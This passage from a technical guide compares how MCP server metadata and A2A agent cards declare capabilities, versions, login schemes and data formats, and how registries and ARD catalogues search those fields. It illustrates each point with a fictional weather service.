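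A client can also propose a structure for the answer. In another of the A2A Project's examples, a client asks for a list of open IT tickets and attaches a schema for the reply, and the agent returns JSON that fits it. But an agent card has no standard field for declaring that the agent will follow a client's schema, so the client can only find out by trying. For a job whose inputs are fixed, it is simpler to offer an MCP tool as well, as Harbour Weather does with `get_forecast`.

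### Capabilities and their errors

The `capabilities` object has the strictest rules of any part of the card. It can declare streaming, push notifications, an extended card and extensions. With streaming, the client keeps a connection open and receives updates as they happen. For push notifications, the client gives the agent a web address to send updates to. Push notifications suit the adviser, which may revise its answer on Friday, because the client doesn't have to keep a connection open for days.

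If a client tries to use one of the first three features and the card doesn't declare it, the agent MUST return a particular error:

| What the client tries to do | Error if the card doesn't declare the feature |
|---|---|
| Receive a stream of updates | `UnsupportedOperationError` |
| Set up push notifications | `PushNotificationNotSupportedError` |
| Fetch the extended card | `UnsupportedOperationError` |

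Leaving a feature out has the same effect as setting it to `false`. Harbour Weather's card omits streaming, so a client that asks for a stream gets the first error in the table. Clients should check the card first to avoid the failed request. Ghumare says a card should declare only the capabilities its agent supports.

These errors are less useful when an agent declares a feature and fails to deliver it. A2A has a specific error for an agent that declares an extended card without setting one up. But if Harbour Weather's push notifications never arrive, the client gets no error. A careful client would also check the task's status from time to time, which every A2A agent has to allow.

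A2A does even less to check the skills a card lists. It has no specific error for a listed skill that the agent doesn't have. The agent might reject the task or report that it failed, but either could happen for many other reasons.

### Extensions

An extension adds something to A2A that the core protocol lacks. The publisher lists it under `capabilities`, with a URI (a unique identifier that usually looks like a web address), a description, any settings, and whether clients must support it. Harbour Weather could write one for event venues:

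```json
"extensions": [
  {
    "uri": "https://harbourweather.example/extensions/venue/v1",
    "description": "Accepts the venue's coordinates and the event's start time",
    "required": false
  }
]
```

A client uses the extension by putting the extension's URI in a request header called `A2A-Extensions` and adding the coordinates and start time to the message's metadata. The adviser then receives labelled values and doesn't have to extract them from a sentence. This is the closest A2A comes to a tool's parameters, but someone has to write code for the extension first. A client without that code gets only the one-line description from the card.

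If Harbour Weather set `required` to `true`, the adviser would have to return an `ExtensionSupportRequiredError` to any client that didn't declare support for the extension. That would exclude most general-purpose clients, so a publisher needs a strong reason to do it.

If a change to an extension would break existing clients, the extension needs a new URI, such as one ending in `v2`. If a client asks for a version that the agent doesn't support, the agent should continue without the extension, unless the extension is required. The agent must not silently switch to an older version.

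The sample code for required extensions in A2A Project's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reads an `extensions` list from the top level of the card, but the specification puts that list inside `capabilities`. The sample code would therefore fail on a card that follows the specification.

### The extended card

An agent can have a second, fuller card, called the extended card, for callers who have logged in. If Harbour Weather offers advice on sailing regattas only to paying customers, it can list that skill on the extended card and leave it off the public one.

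The client first reads the public card, where `extendedAgentCard` is `true` and `securitySchemes` describes the customer key. It gets a key from Harbour Weather separately, for example through a customer website, because A2A doesn't issue keys. Then it sends the key with a request for the extended card. The client should use this card instead of the public one for the rest of the session, or until the card's version changes.

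Different callers can get different extended cards. According to the A2A Project, these cards may include extra skills, usage limits, or settings for one organisation or person. Publishers should still keep passwords and internal addresses out of them, since a customer could leak a card.

MCP's Server Card leaves out tools because one public file can't be correct for every customer. A2A gets around this problem by letting the public card list the skills that everyone may use and the extended card add the rest. But a search service that can read only public cards won't find the regatta skill.

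### Where publishers put the card

An agent's card is usually at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, the address from the wedding example. That address returns only one card, so a company with several agents on the same domain needs to put the other cards elsewhere.

Cards use ordinary HTTP caching and have no special caching fields like MCP's `ttlMs`. The server should specify how long a copy stays fresh and supply an ETag, which it can base on the card's `version` or on a hash of the contents. The hash is safer. If Harbour Weather based the ETag on the version and then edited a skill without changing the version, clients that checked for updates would keep using the old card.

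Not every provider follows the usual arrangement. According to Corti's *Agent cards*, clients must log in even to read a card. Ghumare advises against this because a new client can't discover an agent whose card it can't fetch. Requiring a login may suit a company that deals only with existing customers. The AI company Vectara supports clients on both A2A 0.3 and 1.0, so it publishes two cards. The older card is at the standard address, and the new one is at `/.well-known/a2a/v1/agent-card.json`, according to Vectara's *A2A Protocol*. A version 1.0 client that tried only the standard address would find a card in the old format.

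### What changed between 0.3 and 1.0

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, calls the 0.3 card "relatively flat". Version 1.0 moved several top-level fields into lists and objects. The table combines the A2A Project's account with two name changes (the third and fifth rows) from *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, the docs.rs documentation for an independent software library.

| Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
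|---|---|
| `url`, `preferredTransport` and `additionalInterfaces` | One ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
| One `protocolVersion` for the whole card | A `protocolVersion` for each interface |
| `transport` in an interface | `protocolBinding` |
| `supportsAuthenticatedExtendedCard` at the top level | `extendedAgentCard` inside `capabilities` |
| `security` | `securityRequirements` |
| `stateTransitionHistory` in `capabilities` | Gone |
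| No `tenant` field | An optional `tenant` in each interface, for addresses that serve several agents or customers |

Agents could once use `stateTransitionHistory` to declare that they kept a history of each task's states. The A2A Project dropped it because the protocol had no operation for storing or retrieving that history, so clients could not act on the declaration.

Version 1.0 also added a login method that a card can describe, for devices without a convenient keyboard or browser. It discouraged two older methods that can expose passwords or access tokens, although the project's documents are inconsistent about whether these were removed or only deprecated. The `signatures` field already existed in 0.3, but 1.0 specified how to produce and check a signature.

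These changes break old software. A 0.3 client looks for `url` at the top level, and a card with only the new fields doesn't have one there. A publisher can list both 0.3 and 1.0 interfaces in a new card, but that helps only clients that can find the list. Microsoft warns that moving to 1.0 is a breaking change for both the client and server sides of its agent-building framework. According to Ghumare, the official JavaScript library reached general availability for 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final.

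The old format still appears in documentation. One Google Cloud reference page lists `url`, `preferredTransport` and the other 0.3 fields, while Google's trimmed card for another service uses `supportedInterfaces`. A developer who copies a card from documentation should check its version.

Version 1.0 appears to be the latest release as of December 2026. The A2A Project's *A2A protocol roadmap* (2026), last updated two days before the specification was final, focuses largely on extensions, so new features may arrive as extensions first. The release notes for the project's Python library mention a "hot-fix" to the 1.0 specification, but it concerns the format of error messages and doesn't affect the card.

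## Which fields does client software use to connect, log in and exchange data?

To get an answer from Harbour Weather, a client has to pick an address, agree on a protocol version, log in if the service requires it, and send data in a form the service accepts. An A2A client can find most of this information in the agent card. An MCP client collects it from several places, partly while connecting.

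### Choosing an address

An A2A client takes the address from `supportedInterfaces`. Suppose Harbour Weather offers the Event Weather Adviser in two message formats:

```json
"supportedInterfaces": [
  {
    "url": "https://agents.harbourweather.example/grpc",
    "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  },
  {
    "url": "https://agents.harbourweather.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
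    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }
]
```

gRPC is a compact binary format, while JSON-RPC sends JSON text in ordinary web requests. (A2A's third official format, HTTP+JSON, also uses JSON text.) Under the A2A Project's specification, a client must go down the list and use the first entry it supports. Agno's *A2AClient*, a Python client without gRPC support, could use only the second entry here. The adviser has to offer the same functions in both formats, so the choice doesn't affect what it can do.

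Clients don't always follow the publisher's order. The specification is inconsistent on this, since another passage lets a client choose any format the agent declares. AGNTCY's *a2a-client-lf 0.2.0*, a client library for the Rust programming language, ranks entries by the developer's preference, which is JSON-RPC first by default, and uses the card's order only to break ties. A comment in the code says newer protocol versions also rank higher, but the sorting code doesn't check the version. If exactly one entry's address matches the address where the agent-building framework AG2 found the card, AG2 uses that entry. Otherwise, it uses the first.

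In AG2, the address also determines whether a gRPC connection is encrypted. AG2 encrypts the connection if the address starts with `grpcs://`, but not if it is a bare hostname and port number. Ghumare writes gRPC addresses in the bare form. The A2A specification requires encryption in production, but if Harbour Weather published a bare address and its server accepted unencrypted connections, the adviser would answer normally and nobody would get an error.

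An MCP server's `server.json` can list hosted versions under `remotes` and installable ones under `packages`. Model Context Protocol's *Publishing Remote Servers* lets the host choose between them. This choice matters more than the one between two A2A formats, because the package runs Harbour Weather's code on the user's own computer.

Each remote entry also has a `type`, either `streamable-http` or the older `sse`. The Model Context Protocol project deprecated `sse` in July 2026 and gave developers a year to move away from it. A publisher can offer both at different addresses in the meantime.

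If Harbour Weather ran separate MCP servers in Europe and America, it could publish the template `https://{region}.harbourweather.example/mcp` with a list of permitted regions, and the user would choose one when setting up the server. A2A's nearest equivalent is `tenant`, a routing value that the publisher puts in an interface entry and that the client must copy into every request.

### Agreeing on a protocol version

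Every MCP request includes the protocol version that the client is using. Suppose a client built for the version due in March 2027 contacts Harbour Weather before the company has upgraded. The server has to refuse the request with an error like this one, on the pattern of an example from Model Context Protocol:

```json
{
  "code": -32022,
  "message": "Unsupported protocol version",
  "data": {
    "supported": ["2026-07-28"],
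    "requested": "2027-03-30"
  }
}
```

The client can then choose a version from `supported` and try again. It doesn't need to read a Server Card or send a discovery request first, because the error contains the same information.

A2A clients similarly put the protocol version in an `A2A-Version` header, and the agent returns a `VersionNotSupportedError` if it doesn't support that version. An agent must treat a missing header as version 0.3, so a newer client that omits the header will get version 0.3 behaviour or an error.

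According to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a 0.3 client can't parse a 1.0 card, so it may never send a request. Ghumare describes a 0.3 client that does send a request and gets the version error, which could happen if a developer had given it the agent's address directly.

In both protocols, then, if a server or agent falsely claims to support a version, the first request that relies on the claim usually fails. But client software doesn't always read the claim. By default, MCP's official TypeScript client opens with the handshake from the 2025 versions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. The client sends `server/discover` and uses the result only if a developer turns on an `auto` setting. If Harbour Weather's server supported only the July 2026 version, this client would presumably fail to connect at its default settings, even though it supports that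 version too.

AGNTCY's Rust client compares only the part of an A2A version number before the first dot, and assumes version 1 if it can't read that part as a number. If a publisher mistakenly labelled an entry `v0.3`, the client would therefore treat it as version 1 and send messages in the wrong format.

The A2A specification advises clients that need the latest features to request a particular version and avoid automatic fallback to an older one, because fallback could remove those features without warning.

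### How an A2A card describes login

An agent card can describe five kinds of login under `securitySchemes`:

- an API key, which is a secret string like Harbour Weather's customer key
- standard HTTP authentication, for example with a password or an access token
- OAuth 2.0, in which a separate login service issues access tokens
- OpenID Connect, which adds information about the user's identity to OAuth
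- mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity with a certificate

`securityRequirements` then sets out which of these a client needs. It is a list of alternatives, and each alternative can combine several schemes. Suppose Harbour Weather stopped taking questions from the public and required either a partner login or a customer key together with a certificate. In the notation of the A2A Project's sample card, the list would be:

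```json
[
  { "partnerLogin": ["advice.read"] },
  { "customerKey": [], "clientCertificate": [] }
]
```

The client has to satisfy one of the two objects. Within the second object, it has to satisfy both schemes. `advice.read` is a scope, which is a named permission that the client requests when it logs in. An empty object, `{}`, as a third alternative would mean that a client could also connect without logging in. (The project's Protocol Buffers definition overrides its examples, so a developer should take the exact nesting from there.)

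A skill can have its own requirements too, so Harbour Weather could leave general event advice open and require a key for sailing advice.

The client has to send its credentials with every request. The agent must check each request and reject it if the credentials are missing or invalid, and it should tell the client which scheme to use. If Harbour Weather's card has the wrong header name for the customer key, the agent will reject the first request from any client that follows the card.

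The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because if the card requires a key that the agent never checks, every customer who sends one still gets an answer. The card could also ask for broader scopes than the adviser needs. Customers could still log in, but they would grant unnecessary permissions.

### Do A2A clients read the login fields?

Some A2A clients use the security requirements declared in an agent's card. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes a client that fetches the card, reads these requirements and uses them to find the addresses of the OAuth login service. DataRobot, which hosts agents for companies, has a client that compares the card with its own configuration. If the card declares a certain kind of OAuth login, the developer must have set up a matching login method.

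Other software leaves the work to the developer. In *Improve client auth handling*, an issue on A2A's official Python library, mikeas1 complains that developers have to write most of the authentication code themselves. The library could put a credential in the right header, but the developer still had to supply the credential and connect the parts. mikeas1 proposes that the library read the card when it creates a client and warn the developer if it can't meet the card's requirements. The issue's sample card is in the old 0.3 format, so the library may have improved since.

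The official Java library divides the work similarly. The developer writes a service that obtains a credential for a particular scheme, and the library attaches the credential to requests, as Quarkus' *How to Secure Your A2A Server Agent with Keycloak OAuth2* shows.

The card format in AGNTCY's Rust library includes `security_schemes` and `security_requirements`, but the library's login code does not read either field. It only attaches whatever header the developer has set. In an example in AG2's documentation, the developer also writes the `Authorization` header by hand.

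So a client can parse the login fields correctly without using them. If a developer has typed in the right key, the connection works whether the card's login section is right, wrong or empty. Harbour Weather might not hear about an error in that section until a customer whose client uses it tries to connect.

### How an MCP client finds the login service

Login is optional in MCP. A remote server that uses the protocol's own login method must publish a document called OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026). For Harbour Weather, it might look like this:

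```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.harbourweather.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.harbourweather.example"]
}
```

The document tells the client where the login service is. A typical first login then goes as follows:

1. The client sends a request without an access token, and the server refuses it with the HTTP status 401. The refusal may include the address of the metadata document. That address was once compulsory, but a proposal that the Model Context Protocol project accepted made it optional, so a client may have to look at a well-known address on the server instead.
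2. The client reads the document and contacts the login service, which has a description of its own with the addresses for signing in and getting tokens.
3. The client identifies itself to the login service. The preferred method is a Client ID Metadata Document, in which the client publishes a description of itself. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, still works, but the project has deprecated it.
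4. The person signs in and the login service sends a reply. If the reply includes `iss`, the identity of the service that issued it, the client must check that value, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. This prevents an attack in which a client confuses one login service with another.
5. The client gets an access token and repeats its original request with the token attached.

The client must store its registration details under the identity of the login service that issued them. If Harbour Weather moved to another login service, its customers' clients would have to register again rather than reuse the old details.

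For simpler logins, a host can use the headers listed in `server.json` to ask the user for a key before it connects. A2A cards offer something similar, but unlike `server.json`, they can also list alternative login methods and combinations of methods.

With A2A, a client can tell beforehand whether it has the right credentials. This helps a program that must choose between agents overnight, when nobody is there to sign in. An MCP client is less likely to get outdated information, because it gets the details from the server it is about to use. MCP clients also have less freedom to ignore those details, since the specification requires them to use the metadata document to find the login service.

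### Exchanging data

Once connected, an A2A client reads the card's input and output modes. The adviser accepts `text/plain`, so the client can send the wedding question as text. It can also request an output format, such as PDF, in the request's `acceptedOutputModes` list.

If the client sends a photograph of the garden and the adviser doesn't support images, the adviser should return a `ContentTypeNotSupportedError`. The rules for answers are weaker. Agents SHOULD take `acceptedOutputModes` into account, but A2A defines no specific error for an agent that returns a format it never declared. The media type label on each piece of content is also optional.

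In the A2A Project's IT ticket example, the client asks for `application/json`, but the agent returns the JSON in an ordinary text field with no media type. A program that expects JSON can still read it, but one that relies on the media type couldn't identify the format.

Official software also appears not to check the modes. Ghumare reproduces sample cards for A2A's Python and JavaScript libraries, and both declare the input mode `text` and the output modes `text` and `task-status`. None of these is a media type, such as the `text/plain` used in the specification's examples. If the libraries required media types, these samples would presumably fail.

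MCP's input and output schemas are much more precise than A2A's descriptions of inputs and outputs, so a client can often catch a bad request before sending it, such as a request for a ten-day forecast when the schema allows fewer days.

The July 2026 version of MCP lets these schemas use any feature of JSON Schema's 2020-12 edition, so Harbour Weather's schema could describe an input that is either a place name or a pair of coordinates. It also lets structured results be any JSON value, whereas older versions required objects. Harbour Weather's forecast is a list of days, so a client that connects under an older version, as the official TypeScript client does by default, may have trouble with it.

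Even a strict schema misses many false declarations. Harbour Weather's output schema describes `high` as a temperature in Celsius. If someone switched the server to Fahrenheit and it returned 68, the result would still be a number and pass the check. The model might detect the error because 68 °C is impossible in Bristol. But it probably wouldn't detect the error if the server returned 41 on a cold day, since Bristol could conceivably reach 41 °C in a heatwave.

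### What Google's CX Agent Studio leaves out

CX Agent Studio is Google's product for building customer service agents. Its trimmed agent card keeps the ordered interface list, with each entry's message format, protocol version and `tenant`, so a client has everything it needs to choose an address. The card omits `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements`, `capabilities` and default modes.

Google Cloud's version of a skill keeps the skill's own input and output modes but drops its login requirements. The Event Weather Adviser's event advice skill lists its output modes, so Google's record would show that it can return text or a PDF. But the skill lists no input modes and relies on the card's default, which the trimmed card leaves out, so the record would not show that the adviser accepts text.

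A developer working from this record would have to get the login details elsewhere. The trimmed format shows that Google considers a description of a remote agent usable without the missing fields, though CX Agent Studio may still read them when it first fetches the full card. Another Google Cloud product keeps nearly all the fields of the 0.3 card, including security, capabilities and default modes, so the omission isn't company-wide policy.

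### Which false declarations cause an error?

| Job | MCP field | A2A field | What happens if the declaration is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the service | Address in `remotes`, or an entry in `packages` | `url` in `supportedInterfaces` | The connection or installation fails, unless something else exists at that address |
| Use the right message format | `type` in `remotes`, or `transport` in `packages` | `protocolBinding` | The first exchange fails, or the client tries another entry |
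| Agree on a version | `supportedVersions`, or the list in a Server Card | `protocolVersion` | A request for an unsupported version gets an error |
| Log in | Protected Resource Metadata, or `headers` in `server.json` | `securitySchemes` and `securityRequirements` | Wrong login details lead to a refusal, but a needless requirement causes no error |
| Send a request | `inputSchema` | `defaultInputModes`, or a skill's `inputModes` | The service may reject the input, but nobody notices if it accepts more than it declares |
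| Read the answer | `outputSchema` | `defaultOutputModes`, or a skill's `outputModes` | An MCP client that checks the schema can detect the wrong structure, but not wrong values. A2A requires no error |

When a client needs a correct value in a field to complete its next step, a wrong value tends to cause a failure the first time the field is used. If Harbour Weather misspells its address, the first customer to try it will get an error. The publisher has a strong incentive to fix the mistake because it can't serve anyone until it does.

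A field can stay false for years if the exchange works without it. For example, no client needs the organisation's name in the `provider` field to send a question. The output modes can also stay false as long as customers can read whatever the adviser sends.

An address or version can stay wrong if no client relies on it. If nearly all customers use the first entry in `supportedInterfaces`, the second could be broken for months without anyone noticing. Fallback can also hide a broken first entry. When AGNTCY's client can't set up a connection for one entry, it writes a message to its debugging log and tries the next. If that works, the customer gets an answer and has no reason to complain to Harbour Weather.

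Publishers are also unlikely to notice when they declare too little. Suppose the adviser can read a venue's floor plan as a PDF, but Harbour Weather forgot to list PDF as an input mode. Clients that check the list would never send one, so the company would have no failed requests to investigate.

### A working address can belong to an impostor

All these errors indicate incompatibility, so they don't reveal an impostor whose agent is compatible. Someone could copy Harbour Weather's agent card, replace the address with their own, and run an agent that supports the right version, returns plain text and accepts any customer key. Every step would succeed, and the impostor would have the customer's key and the wedding question.

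A2A clients SHOULD check the server's security certificate, which shows that they have reached the domain in the address. They need separate proof that Harbour Weather owns that domain.

Clients can limit the damage by restricting where they send a credential. AGNTCY's login code adds the same header to every request, and the card determines where those requests go. In mikeas1's proposal for the Python library, the developer would register each API key for a domain. The client could then leave a key registered for harbourweather.example out of requests to any other domain, even if a card listed that domain.

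## Which fields decide whether a server or agent is found?

If a client already knows Harbour Weather's domain, it fetches the agent card from the well-known address, and the card's wording doesn't affect whether it finds the agent. Otherwise, a search service compares a query with some of the fields that Harbour Weather filled in and returns a shortlist. A model or a person then chooses from that shortlist, so they can't choose an entry that the search missed.

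A search service can match a field against the words of the query, use it to filter entries, or just return it for display. Publishers can't tell from the format of `server.json` or an agent card how a field will be used, because that depends on the service.

### The official registry matches only names

The official MCP Registry's search matches only server names, according to a third-party guide from MCPBundles. To search descriptions, an agent has to download the entries page by page and filter them itself.

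Anthropic runs a subregistry, a catalogue that copies or extends the official registry and offers the same interface. Its search also matches a server only if the name contains the whole query as unbroken text, so Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* advises agents to search for `weather` rather than `weather forecast server`. The software companies Stacklok and WSO2 document the same name-only match for their own registries.

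Harbour Weather's server is named `example.harbourweather/forecast`, so a search for `weather` finds it. A search for `harbour weather` fails because the name has no space, even though the server's title is "Harbour Weather". Anthropic's subregistry returns the title, description, repository, packages and remote addresses with each result, but doesn't search them. A client can also filter by version and by the date of the last update.

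Such a basic search makes more sense for a registry that mainly supplies other catalogues, to which Model Context Protocol leaves curation and extras such as ratings. If the official search matched descriptions, publishers would also have a reason to fill them with popular search terms.

Some software for choosing servers searches more text. According to 1MCP's *registry search*, the command-line client 1MCP matches a query against names and descriptions, and can filter by status, package type and transport. By default it shows only active servers, so Harbour Weather would disappear from the results if its status changed to `deprecated`. Smithery, a catalogue, offers semantic search, which compares meanings as well as words, and a separate search for individual tools across all its servers.

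The table shows what these rules imply for three queries about the Harbour Weather server, whose description is "Weather forecasts for any place, up to seven days ahead".

| Query | Names only | Names and descriptions | Semantic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weather` | Found | Found | Found |
| `seven days` | Missed | Found | Probably found |
| `umbrella` | Missed | Missed | Possibly found |

### Private registries search tools and skills too

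The official registry doesn't accept servers that only a narrow group can reach, such as those on a company's internal network. Companies can list these in a private registry, along with public services they have approved.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a registry called AWS Agent Registry, which holds both MCP servers and A2A agents. According to AWS's *Search for registry records*, each query runs a keyword search and a semantic search at the same time. The keyword search compares words and gives the most weight to the record's name, followed by the description and the protocol definition (the MCP server definition or agent card), which count equally. The semantic search turns the query and each record into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for records whose vectors are close to the query's, so "Book a flight" can find a record called `travel-reservation-service`.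 A record that does well in both searches ranks above one that does well in only one.

AWS indexes the full protocol definition, including tool names, tool descriptions and parameter names. Harbour Weather's definition of `get_forecast` can therefore help people find the server there. It can't help in the official registry, because `server.json` doesn't contain tools.

Filters on AWS cover only a record's name, version and type, and they remove entries before ranking. A developer who had saved a search filtered to version `1.4.0` would no longer find Harbour Weather once it moved to `1.5.0`. AWS also warns against putting a filter in the query. "Find all MCP servers for weather forecasts" may return weather agents as well, because the semantic search treats "MCP servers" as part of the topic.

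None of this matters until someone approves the record. AWS never returns drafts, rejected records or deprecated ones, however well they match.

Google Cloud has a similar product, but its documentation is inconsistent about which fields are searched. According to *Search for agents, tools, and skills*, a search for MCP servers checks the display name, description, identifier, and the names and descriptions of tools. *MCP Tools Reference* lists only the identifier, resource name and display name as searchable. Suppose a company registers a server as "Harbour Weather", with an identifier and resource name based on `harbour-weather`, and the word "forecast" appears only in its description and tools. A search for `forecast` would find the server under the first list but not the second. Adding "Forecast" to the display name would make it findable under both.

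The discrepancy is smaller for A2A agents. The guide lists the names, descriptions and tags of skills, while the API reference page, Google Cloud's *Method*, adds their IDs and example requests. In the Event Weather Adviser's card, the word "wedding" appears only in an example, so a keyword search for `wedding` would find the adviser only if the API reference page is right.

Google's registry also returns behaviour hints for each tool, but neither page lists them as searchable. A developer who wanted only read-only tools would have to search by topic, then check the hints. Neither list of searchable agent fields includes the agent card's `provider` field, so naming the organisation there wouldn't help customers find the agent by searching for the organisation's name.

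### AI Catalog and ARD

A user may not care whether an answer comes from an MCP server or an A2A agent. *AI Catalog*, a draft format, lets a publisher list both in one file, usually at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`. The file can also list several A2A agents on one domain.

Each entry is a wrapper. It has an identifier, a display name, a media type that tells the client what kind of thing it describes, and either a link to the original document or a copy of it. The draft maps an MCP server's `server.json` to an entry like this:

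| In `server.json` | In the catalogue entry |
|---|---|
| `name` | `identifier` |
| `title` | `displayName` |
| `description` and `version` | The same fields |
| `repository` | Inside `metadata` |
| `packages`, `remotes`, environment variables | Left in the original document |
| No equivalent | `tags`, `publisher` and optional identity proofs |

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) adds a standard way to search such entries. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* introduced it in June 2026. AGNTCY (2026) distinguishes three layers: the format (AI Catalog), the search interface (ARD), and the directory, which stores and indexes the entries.

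The current version of ARD is 0.91, from 26 August 2026, and it is still a proposal. Bu, Guha and Smith, in *ARD Specification* (2026), rebuilt the entry format on JSON-LD, a way of labelling data so that publishers can borrow terms from other vocabularies, and kept existing entries valid. The field details below come from version 0.5, which Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, published in May. Harbour Weather's file might look like this:

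```json
{
  "specVersion": "1.0",
  "host": { "displayName": "Harbour Weather" },
  "entries": [
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:harbourweather.example:forecast",
      "displayName": "Harbour Weather",
      "type": "application/mcp-server+json",
      "url": "https://mcp.harbourweather.example/mcp/server-card",
      "description": "Weather forecasts for any place, up to seven days ahead",
      "capabilities": ["get_forecast"],
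      "representativeQueries": [
        "will it rain in Bristol tomorrow",
        "get the five-day forecast for Leeds"
      ]
    },
    {
      "identifier": "urn:air:harbourweather.example:event-adviser",
      "displayName": "Event Weather Adviser",
      "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
      "url": "https://harbourweather.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
      "description": "Advises on the weather for outdoor events",
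      "tags": ["weather", "events"],
      "representativeQueries": [
        "should we hire a tent for our wedding on Saturday",
        "is it too windy for a kite festival"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

(The May draft had `urn:ai:` at the start of each identifier. The project later changed it to `urn:air:`.)

ARD adds `capabilities` and `representativeQueries` to the basic entry. `capabilities` can hold the names of tools or skills, so a search service can filter on them without opening the original document. This partly makes up for the Server Card not listing tools, although the `capabilities` list can also go out of date. `representativeQueries` should contain two to five requests that the listed service can handle, which search services can convert into vectors for ranking.

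A search service that reads only the wrapper can index everything in the example above. It will miss that `get_forecast` requires a location and that the adviser can return a PDF, because those facts are in the original documents. A service may also open those documents, but a publisher can't rely on that.

### One query through ARD

Suppose a chat program has no weather tool, and someone asks whether to take an umbrella to Bristol. The program sends this to an ARD search service:

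```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "will I need an umbrella in Bristol tomorrow",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/mcp-server+json"] }
  },
  "federation": "none",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

1. The service has already copied Harbour Weather's file into its index. Every ARD service must be able to collect these files from the web. It can find them at the well-known address, or through a line in a site's `robots.txt`, a link in a web page or a DNS record.
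2. The filter removes the Event Weather Adviser, which has a different `type`.
3. The service compares the text with the remaining entries. No Harbour Weather field contains "umbrella", but "will it rain in Bristol tomorrow" is close in meaning, so the forecast server should rank well. ARD doesn't prescribe a ranking formula, and another service might put it lower.
4. The service returns the entry with a relevance score from 0 to 100, say 91. Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat the score as a rating of trust or safety.
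5. The chat program follows the `url` to the Server Card, connects to the server and requests its tools. Only now does it get the definition of `get_forecast`.

If `federation` is set to `auto`, the default, the service would also query other search services and merge their results. If it is set to `referrals`, the service would return their addresses and let the program choose which to query.

An entry has to match every field in the filter, though one matching value per field is enough. A small omission can therefore exclude a good match. If the chat program had also filtered on the tag `weather`, the search would have excluded the forecast server, because Harbour Weather gave tags only to the adviser.

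The media type can cause the same problem. The May draft uses `application/mcp-server+json` for MCP servers, but a sample search from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, filters on `application/mcp-server-card+json`. If that service compares the two strings exactly, Harbour Weather's entry won't appear in searches that use this filter.

### Few publishers have an ARD catalogue

*ARD* (2026), from the API research site API Evangelist, reports that nine of 37,751 reachable domains had an AI Catalog file in July 2026. The domains came from a catalogue of companies with APIs, which probably has a higher share of early adopters than the web as a whole.

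Four of the nine publishers had no `representativeQueries` and two had no descriptions, so their entries gave a search service little to match beyond a name. Two others failed the official conformance test because they still used the old `urn:ai:` prefix. API Evangelist also found only four search services, and no client that queried them without a developer setting it up by hand.

These figures predate version 0.91, and more sites may have published a catalogue since. Southern (2026) reported in September, in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery*, that Google had added a check for ARD to Lighthouse, its tool for testing websites. The check was due to appear in Chrome's developer tools, where many web developers would see it. This could lead more sites to publish catalogues, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to search them.

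For now, Harbour Weather would probably gain more customers from good entries in the MCP Registry and the private registries of large companies than from an ARD catalogue. But the catalogue takes little work to write, since most of it repeats text the company already has.

### Tool search inside a host

The same problem arises after installation. A host can give the model all of its tool definitions, but Bu and colleagues argue that this doesn't scale. If a company's assistant had ten servers with 30 tools each, and each definition were 400 tokens long (tokens are the small chunks of text that models read), the definitions would take up 120,000 tokens before anyone asked a question.

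With tool search, the host keeps the definitions in an index outside the model's context. The model starts with one tool for searching that index and perhaps a few others it often needs. For the umbrella question, the model searches for something like "rain forecast". The host finds the best matches, say five, and adds only those definitions to the context. The model then picks one of those tools and calls it as usual.

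A host can index more than a public registry can, because it has the full tool definitions. It could match names, descriptions, parameters or all of them, and the choice can decide whether the model ever sees `get_forecast`, whose description is "Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead". A keyword search for `rain` would find this tool only if the host indexes output schemas and splits the output field name `rainChance` into words. Semantic search would probably find it either way. Harbour Weather could avoid the problem by changing the description to "Get temperatures and chance of rain for a place, up to seven days ahead".

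If the search misses the tool, the model may answer without it or reply that it has no weather data. It may also search again with other words, which takes more time. When only a few tools are installed, loading them all is simpler.

A model can search outside the host in much the same way. Google Cloud offers its registry search as an MCP tool called `search_mcp_servers`, and AWS and Hugging Face also let MCP clients search their collections. A model could look for a weather server during a conversation, but the host would still have to decide whether to connect to a server that nobody has approved.

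### What a publisher can do about it

Harbour Weather can't control which fields a search uses. An exact output schema and a correct `provider` entry help customers who have already found the service, but they don't help anyone find it through a search that matches only names.

The easiest improvement is therefore to the name. The company can't change the namespace, `example.harbourweather`, but it chooses the part after the slash. If its domain were `harbourmet.example`, a search for `weather` in the official registry would miss a server called `example.harbourmet/forecast` but find one called `example.harbourmet/weather-forecast`. A publisher should choose the name carefully before the first release, because clients and catalogues also use it to identify the server.

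After the name, the description matters most. It should include the words customers use, such as "rain" and "temperature", within the registry's 100-character limit. Tool and skill descriptions matter in private registries and inside hosts, and example requests matter where the search service reads them.

Relevant wording makes a server easier to find, whether or not the wording is true. If Harbour Weather changed "seven days" to "thirty days" everywhere, it would match more queries for long-range forecasts, and none of these searches would test whether it could produce such forecasts.

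## Which fields decide which tool or agent a model calls?

Suppose someone has installed Harbour Weather's server and two rival weather servers, and then asks whether to take an umbrella. All three servers could answer, so the language model has to pick one, based on a small part of what the publishers declared.

### What reaches the model

For each tool, the host usually sends the model a name, a description and an input schema. The name often joins the server's name to the tool's. Harbour Weather's tool might reach the model like this:

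```json
{
  "name": "harbour-weather__get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the forecast for a place, up to seven days ahead",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": { "type": "string" },
      "days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 7 }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

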